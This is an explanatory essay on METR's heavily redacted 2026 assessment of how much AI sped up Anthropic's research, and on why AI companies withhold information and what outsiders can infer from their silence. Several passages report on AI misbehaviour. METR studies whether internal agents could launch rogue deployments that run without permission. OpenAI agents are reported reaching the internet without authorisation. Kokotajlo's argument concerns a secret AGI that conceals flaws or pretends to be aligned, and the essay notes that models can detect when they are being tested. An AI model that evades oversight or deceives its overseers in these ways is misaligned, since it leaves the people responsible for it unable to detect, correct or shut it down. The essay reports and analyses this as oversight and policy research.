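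METR had limited access. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had produced. It could check what the company inferred from those scores, but it would have had more trouble spotting a flaw in the tests.

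METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mainly for analysing data. One member of METR's team had talked to Anthropic about a job and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and outsiders cannot tell whether the findings would have embarrassed the company.

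Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

### Measuring the pace

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR put Anthropic's models on a timeline, including some that the company never released. For those it could use the day on which most employees got access. It then compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

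acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, which means Anthropic progressed nearly twice as fast as before. If the earlier pace was about 15.7 points a year, as the analysis of Anthropic's graph suggested, the new pace would be about 30.

METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows only for error in each model's score, not for METR's choice of which models to include or its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies. Other reasonable choices and assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

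The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more impressive than it was. The best models now get nearly full marks on many of the tests, so those tests are less useful for measuring further improvement.

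Most of the METR team estimated a speed-up of about 2x after also weighing evidence they could not publish, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies to tasks that someone can state clearly and grade. METR was unsure how far the gains extended to less defined research work, such as choosing which question to ask next.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

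Anthropic's staff feel much more than twice as productive. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they said that the best internal model made them, on average, about twelve times faster at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that they also measure individual speed, not the overall pace of research, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

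Some invented figures show how both numbers could be right. Suppose that half the time needed to improve a model goes on staff's own work and half on waiting for computers. If AI makes the first half twelve times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the total time falls to

0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5 = 0.54

of what it was. The company would then improve its models only about 1.8 times as fast, despite employees who truthfully reported a twelvefold gain.

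METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip experiments that would have taken a day or two to program, and now tried far more of their ideas. Anthropic's staff had not agreed on how much AI had contributed, even though they had access to everything METR had seen and more.

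People were still doing the most important thinking. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the main parts of model training, though researchers mentioned "signs of life". So Anthropic was using AI to speed up its research but had not reached recursive self-improvement without people.

### What outsiders could already estimate

Someone who followed only Anthropic's public models could have explained the same record by treating Claude Mythos Preview as an unusually large advance in an otherwise normal pace of progress. Mowshowitz had always doubted this explanation but considered it defensible until METR published scores for internal models, which continued the faster trend.

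Early on, a single breakthrough is hard to tell apart from a lasting increase in the pace of progress. If models normally gain 16 points a year, a breakthrough that adds 8 points without changing that pace would bring the total gain after six months to 16 points. A permanent doubling of the pace would give the same total. After two years, the totals would be 40 points with the breakthrough and 64 with the doubled pace. Testing more models, and testing them sooner, helps show which is happening, but only the company has those models.

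The private data changed the best estimate much less. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had already published a figure of about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models, and the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. The Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published six weeks before Mowshowitz's post, gave at least 1.5. All of these figures fall within METR's interval. A careful reader of system cards could therefore have come close to METR's number, though still by relying on figures that Anthropic chose to publish.

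Experts outside the company had nonetheless expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz barely changed his own forecasts and argued that insiders had been saying all along that things looked grim. Dario Amodei, for example, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. METR's assessment makes those warnings look more credible. But Greenblatt's forecast may not have been far off, since METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 times either.

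### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report, its case about how dangerous its models are, and keeps a fuller private version. In the public report of August 2026, it said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa quotes it, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

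Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public sentence was consistent with this best guess. But a reader would probably have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was sure, when privately it had left the question open. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had mostly withheld its own doubt, which the public learned of about three months later.

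The public report did contain useful information about unreleased work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The public could therefore learn from the report that Anthropic had a better research assistant than any it sold.

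The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal reading of the assessment and the policy, thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

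On November 10, five days after METR's publication, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company has observed such a speed-up or only expects one. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. It therefore did not concede that its August wording had been wrong. Its forecasts were among the material it had removed from METR's assessment, so investors could not examine much of the basis for the decision.

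### Earlier looks inside

METR had disagreed with Anthropic before, in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of the problem was a survey of staff who had used the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research itself. Six months later, METR reported roughly that kind of acceleration from inside the company.

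METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field since its release. This outside evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion better than the evidence in the company's own report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

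In a broader exercise earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow within months. METR published the report on May 19, and a week later agents in OpenAI's research network were on the internet without permission.

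METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions in that exercise removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably made this easier, because METR could use its own tests, system cards and published research to support claims about what agents might do. Assessing how quickly a company is improving its methods, however, requires details of those methods, which its competitors want to know.

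The companies still had considerable influence. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR also admitted that it needs good relationships with companies and had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies.

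METR did two smaller pieces of work for Anthropic between that exercise and the November assessment. One was a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) summarised on September 1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks and ten working days of access to the model, and it could edit METR's text before METR signed it off. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, using only the internal version. Older terms governed this review and allowed Anthropic to veto all of it.

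| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | Could redact its own information or leave silently, but could not block the industry-wide report | Little that mattered to the conclusions |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit | Not stated |
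| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Internal data, about fifteen interviews and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic cut a great deal from METR's November review but nothing from the October one, even though METR had stronger rights in November. So we can't reliably tell from the terms alone how much the public will learn.

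### What Anthropic removed in November

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much the company's methods are improving, apart from added computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

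The most serious loss may be METR's reasoning about bottlenecks, of which readers have very little. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Whether that is realistic depends on what might slow the work down, such as a shortage of computing power or of experiments worth running.

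Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That gives METR a reason to soften its criticism, so its complaint deserves some weight.

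METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to read it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to print. That may be so, but the missing pages don't prove it. The people with the most information could narrow the range of possible answers but could not settle on one. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

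On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the UK's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic to ask for a full copy of the redacted assessment. The company refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote on its behalf, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR and accepted that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

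The chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) accepted that there could be good reason to leave commercial secrets unpublished, but argued that this didn't justify withholding them from a parliamentary committee that would read them in confidence. Byrne added that Anthropic's explanation strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. The committee gave the company until December 11 to hand over a confidential copy.

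## Why do AI companies and researchers keep work secret?

Anthropic redacted METR's assessment out of concern that the details could speed up other developers, a reason for secrecy that predates the company. AI companies and researchers also keep work secret to make money, prevent misuse, guard against theft and avoid lawsuits. Most of these reasons can justify hiding a method for building more capable models, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding evidence that a model is dangerous. Companies can still use them for that purpose.

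### Keeping ideas from rivals

OpenAI's founders were discussing when to become less open within a month of announcing the company. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints Sutskever's email of January 2, 2016, about the blog post Hassabis had sent Musk. Sutskever summarised the post's argument about a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump to superhuman AI: if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

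After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to show that he had agreed to this. The quotation in the main text stops just before the part about recruitment. That part suggests OpenAI was open partly to hire people. This motive would weaken once it could attract them with money.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter was still online in June 2026, and both predictions have partly come true. OpenAI now keeps many of its training methods secret, while its system cards describe tests and failures at length. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of the company's commitments, does not mention publishing research.

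The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, went further in November 2018. Soares (2018), its director, announced that it would keep most results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because release would improve safety. Soares worried that theoretical work on alignment might also help people build more capable AI. Some ideas are like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed error bounds, which makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. Others are like probability theory, which can't be used by itself to recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering methods that can. Since it is hard to tell in advance what an idea will lead to, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

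Researchers at the institute also reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, because other scientists would give less feedback and donors could not tell whether the work was worth funding. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the decision to keep research private was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences. In 2024 the institute moved its main effort to policy and public outreach because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

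### Keeping tools from criminals

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong choice. Over the next nine months it released larger versions in stages, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out.

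OpenAI released the full model that November. By then it knew of five other groups that had replicated the model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Altman now calls the original fear "a misplaced worry", but says OpenAI learned from it to release models gradually so that society can adapt.

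OpenAI had to decide before it knew how people would use GPT-2, so the lack of misuse does not prove that its caution was foolish. The replications show that withholding the model could delay access to such a model by only a few months. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, was running Anthropic when it withheld Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had, since its model could already break into major operating systems.

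### Keeping the profits

OpenAI openly gave a commercial reason for secrecy in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for leaving out the model's size, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how OpenAI assembled the data and trained the model. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so freely, Fox Business reported in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Such omissions have since become common.

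Google had a particular reason to regret publishing the transformer, the design that GPT models use, in 2017. The company patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla points out in an article by 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. Early in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google told its researchers that they could publish findings only after it had had a chance to use them in products.

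Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules again in 2025, introducing stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI, the Financial Times reported. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules may have cost the lab researchers. Its share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Rivals' pay and Google's growing focus on products probably also contributed. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026, DeepMind staff were objecting to contracts that restrict what they can say about the company.

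In a study described in an article by 许, the metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues found that over half of 317 private AI companies that had each been worth more than $1 billion had never led a scientific paper or preprint. An AI company gains little by describing a technical advance, whereas a drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from its patent. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies often announce their work, so it understates how much they disclose.

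### Thieves and lawsuits

In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of staff discussions about its technology. OpenAI had told its employees but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives saw no threat to national security. The theft is a good argument for restricting access to research, but not for hiding the theft itself, since disclosing it would have helped outsiders judge whether OpenAI could protect a more dangerous model.

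Legal risk gives companies a strong reason to hide their training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by authors, the court unsealed an email about training on LibGen, a library of pirated books. In the email, a Meta product manager listed ways to reduce the legal risk, including not disclosing that the company had used LibGen.

### When does publishing do more harm than good?

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave researchers a vocabulary for these worries. It defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it, as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus could. An idea can be hazardous even without the details, because people may start work on something once they learn it is possible. Bostrom also includes a firm's loss of intellectual property and the damage embarrassing facts do to a reputation. Calling something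 an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to hide it, because the harm may fall only on the company with the secret.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about science and code from openness about safety measures and goals. He thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but that sharing science and code could later narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives. A company six months ahead of its rivals could spend five months on safety and still finish first. If publishing its methods cut the lead to one month, the same precautions would put it four months behind. Sharing safety measures doesn't have this drawback unless they also make models more capable, and Bostrom thought it was probably beneficial.

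In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. Security researchers often favour publishing software flaws, because the software's maker can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that this reasoning may not carry over to AI, since no software update can stop people from believing forged text.

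In their account, the balance depends on what attackers could learn anyway, how well each side can use the knowledge, and whether defenders can find and spread a fix. For superintelligence, the "attackers" must include well-meaning companies that would build a dangerous system by accident. The table applies these conditions to two things a company might publish.

| Condition | A method for making models more capable | A record of a model's misbehaviour |
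|---|---|---|
| Could attackers learn it anyway? | Often, but perhaps months later | Usually not, if only the developer has the model |
| Could they use it? | Yes, if they have enough computing power | Rarely, unless it includes a working attack |
| Could defenders use it? | Only indirectly, for instance to prepare for faster progress | Yes, to look for the same fault in their own systems |
| Is there a fix they could spread? | No | Sometimes, such as closing a hole in a test environment |

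The case for hiding a powerful training method is fairly strong on these conditions, if rivals would not soon discover it themselves. Disclosing a record of misbehaviour usually helps defenders more than attackers. For example, OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own files and find three more victims.

Evidence about risks is sometimes hard to separate from information a company has reason to keep secret. A log of a successful break-in may contain instructions for repeating it, and evidence about the pace of research may, as in METR's assessment, reveal a company's methods. Security researchers wait for a vulnerability to be repaired before they publish the details. Waiting is less useful for protecting a company's methods, because a useful training method does not stop being useful after a few months. A company can still share the evidence confidentially with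 governments or evaluators.

### Reasons that can also hide danger

Fear of misuse can justify withholding a working attack, and fear of theft can justify restricting access to model weights. Neither justifies a company concealing that its model attacked somebody. Concern about helping rivals can justify more secrecy, including about some measurements of how fast research is progressing, but a company could usually describe an accident without explaining how it trained the model that caused it.

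Commercial advantage is the most troublesome reason, because bad news about a product helps competitors even if it reveals no useful method. According to Nolan, the Financial Times found that DeepMind's 2025 rules made it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques and work that exposed weaknesses in its products. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that researchers could not publish some papers at all, including those with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. Delaying a paper about a flaw that criminals could exploit might protect users, but delaying one that merely showed Gemini was worse than a rival would protect only Google.

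An earlier dispute at Google shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. In 2020 the company asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models. Fortune (2020) reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's standards. Gebru and members of the team disputed this. A company may reasonably reject weak research, but Google relied on the technology that this paper criticised. The paper appeared the following year, so other researchers could at least assess it themselves.

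Concern about trade secrets can also restrict what independent evaluators publish. In October 2026, Reuters reported that this concern had led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over evaluators' publications (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

Avoiding legal liability is the worst of the five justifications from the public's point of view. The more harm a model has done, the more a company stands to lose by admitting it, so companies have the strongest motive for secrecy when outsiders most need to know.

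### The case against building AGI in secret

A company could also hide the existence of an entire system. Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that this will happen by default with AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that someone would train AGI before 2030. He expected the developer's leaders to keep it secret while using it to build better systems, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down by the government. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding.

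But Kokotajlo expected the leaders to tell the White House. A president who had approved the secrecy would probably see a whistleblower as a traitor. A few executives and officials would then decide, for example, whether to spend months on a redesign that made the system's thoughts easier to read but reduced its power. They would also decide what to do if the system behaved well but might be pretending.

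Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo predicted that people inside an AGI project would have equally grave arguments, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. Rockets still blow up even though engineers work with well-understood laws of physics. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training. They can learn from many failures and try again, but they can't learn from a flaw that the system conceals. Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was that the system would be misaligned and the people in charge would believe it was aligned.

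Secrecy would be dangerous even if the developers were right to trust the system, because they could use it to seize power, or just to avoid punishment for earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo had opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that so much power would tempt even well-meaning people. He wanted safety documents, access for outside researchers, and a promise from chief executives not to build AGI in secret. Under his proposals, companies would have to publish their best internal scores once models passed agreed thresholds, and employees could criticise the safety case online without prior approval. He estimated that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the systems, though he was not confident about the particular proposals.

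One commenter doubted the comparison with the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies learned the secrets, because American AI companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviets did. The commenter argued that competitors could use published scores and employees' accounts of internal use to decide which research to copy and to raise money for it. Another commenter replied that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while the public hears the same rumours without a credible source and can dismiss them as hype. That reply is reasonable for test scores, but weaker for detailed accounts of how a company uses its models.

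The sceptical commenter also thought that the companies with the best-kept secrets might be the most careful, in which case forced openness would help reckless competitors catch up. The commenter saw a 2 to 20 percent chance that public pressure would make spending on safety worse, for instance by drawing attention to other controversies. On misuse, the commenter came to accept that outside researchers could safely use powerful models if companies limited each person's use and had people read roughly one in a thousand transcripts.

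Another objection was that openness would not spread power, because whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals controls the future, and a government that learned of the project might take it over. This is a serious problem for Kokotajlo's hope that the public would gain a say, but secrecy does not help solve it.

The prediction has only partly come true so far. The companies that Mills described in November 2026 were using models far stronger than their public ones, but they did not deny it. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that secrecy would hide much, since everyone could see that the next improvements would be longer tasks, better memory and fewer made-up facts. But as the case of Mythos Preview showed, people can foresee such improvements without knowing when a company's staff start using the better model.

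## What can outsiders infer from what a company chooses to publish?

A company that publishes no result for a safety test may be hiding a bad one. It may also never have run the test, or have a good result that it doesn't want competitors to see. Economists showed in the 1980s that outsiders can learn a great deal from this kind of silence when there is no innocent explanation for it, but AI companies usually have several.

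### When silence gives away bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that a seller may be unable to hide bad news by staying silent. Suppose ten companies each have a different safety score from 1 to 10. Everybody knows that each company knows its own score, publishing is free, and anyone can check a published score. If all ten stayed silent, customers would assume that each had the average score of 5.5, so the companies with 6 or more would publish. The silent companies would then have scores of 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the company with a score of 1 is silent, and customers can tell its score from its silence.

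In a study published in 2000, Alan Mathios found part of this pattern in American supermarkets. Before the law required nutrition labels, every low-fat salad dressing had one, but most of the fattier dressings did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once labels were required, so shoppers had apparently not fully inferred that a missing label meant a high fat content.

Unravelling can stop early if any of the assumptions is false. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when outsiders aren't sure a company has the information, it can keep quiet about bad news and pass for a company that never ran the test.

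Robert Verrecchia had shown in 1983 that a cost of publishing also protects silent companies. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because rivals learn something from it. If every company below some cut-off *c* stays silent, outsiders will assume that a silent company has the average score of that group, *c* / 2. A company exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing, so

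*c* − 10 = *c* / 2

and *c* is 20. Companies below 20 stay silent, and outsiders credit each of them with a score of 10. If publishing cost 30 points, the cut-off would rise to 60 and most companies would say nothing.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI models, 20 have a serious problem. The developers don't know which ones are faulty, run a perfect test on 70 of the models, and publish only good results. Of the 70 tested models, 14 have the problem and 56 do not, so the developers publish 56 good results and stay silent about the other 44 models. All 20 faulty models are among those 44, so silence about a model raises the probability that it has the problem from 20 percent to 20 / 44, or about 45 percent.

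If the developers also withhold half of their good results for commercial reasons, they publish 28 and stay silent about 72 models, 20 of which are faulty. Silence then raises the probability that a model is faulty only to 20 / 72, or about 28 percent.

In general, if *p* is the original probability of a problem, *t* the chance that a developer ran the test, and *s* the share of good results it publishes, then

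probability of a problem after silence = *p* / (1 − *t* × (1 − *p*) × *s*)

The table uses this formula with the original probability kept at 20 percent.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Probability of a problem after silence, if developers publish every good result | Probability of a problem after silence, if they publish half |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 23% |
| 70% | 45% | 28% |
| 90% | 71% | 31% |
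| 100% | 100% | 33% |

Grossman and Milgrom's result is the 100 percent in the bottom row. In the last column, it makes little difference whether outsiders know that the test took place. When companies have legitimate reasons to keep many harmless things secret, outsiders can infer less from silence, because a company that is hiding a danger looks much like the others.

Companies also publish some bad news voluntarily. If the developers in the first version of the example published half their bad results, they would be silent about 37 models, 13 of them faulty. The probability that a model is faulty, given their silence about it, would then be 35 percent instead of 45.

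Real tests are not perfect either. If the test missed half the problems, 7 of the 14 faulty models would pass. The developers could then honestly publish 63 good results, but 7 of those models, or 11 percent, would have the problem. So outsiders have to discount good results as well as silence, especially when some models can detect when they are being tested.

### How much do AI companies disclose?

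Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities score AI companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from training data to whistleblower protection. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of 41 points out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year and Meta's fell by 29.

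Some of the fall comes from changes in how the researchers measured disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored some companies for the first time. Companies also cooperated less. In 2025, 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74 percent in 2024. Anthropic did not, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

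The evidence of a retreat is clearer when a company stops disclosing something specific. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used to train its main model, but a year later it did not.

Scores had risen earlier, when the researchers asked companies for reports in 2024 and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The companies had evidently been able to publish this information all along, and had left some of it out only because nobody had asked for it.

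Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If unravelling were occurring, the most careful of the five would have published more to set itself apart. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before buying than consumers do.

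A low score is not evidence that a company is hiding dangers. The index counts disclosure of water use and disclosure of risk thresholds as one indicator each, so a company could raise its score considerably without publishing anything about loss of control.

Computing power is a useful test of the theory because outsiders know that companies have the figures. Ritchie (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies need them to report to regulators. Yet no developer had published the figure for any model on Ritchie's timeline of leading models. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and almost none of the past year's leading models had one.

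Figures on computing power would help people judge how fast AI could improve. If progress comes mostly from more computing power, it will be limited by the time it takes to build chip factories and power lines, but it could go much faster if it comes mostly from better methods. A high figure is not clearly good or bad news for the company that publishes it, and a low one might mean that the company had fallen behind or that it had found a method that needs less computing power, which rivals would want to copy. Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies only when outsiders agree on which results are better, so silence about computing power reveals little about danger.

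Altman promised in September 2026 to be "extremely transparent", and Amodei wrote that the public deserved to know what was going on. Ritchie argues that their companies could publish these numbers the same day. One reader replied that companies count computing operations in different ways, which would make the numbers hard to compare. The published numbers would still be much better than estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 30.

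Anthropic did publish some unusual information that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company said it wanted the public to see how fast work inside AI companies was moving. If its rivals published the same measurements, any rival that later stopped would have to explain why.

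### Late and missing safety documents

Silence is more suspicious when a company has promised to publish. At a White House meeting in July 2023, leading AI companies committed to report on the safety of significant new models. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without a safety report. The information came out weeks later. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* points out that until then, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities. As Dye described, outsiders in this situation cannot distinguish a company with a bad result from one with no result.

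Google denied breaking its commitments, and some people argued that it had never promised to publish on the day of release. Google first published a six-page model card, its name for a system card, and said a fuller technical report would follow. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the model card "meager", according to Fortune.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes Google's statement in the model card that the model had passed an early-warning threshold, and that versions released within months might be able to help significantly with major cyberattacks. Anyone who had taken the delay as a bad sign was partly right, although the delay may have had nothing to do with the result.

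OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in spring 2025 with no system card. On March 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.4 in two versions, Thinking and Pro, and published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) first argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many risky tasks and, given the missing card, that OpenAI had released it without safety tests. They later had to correct that conclusion.

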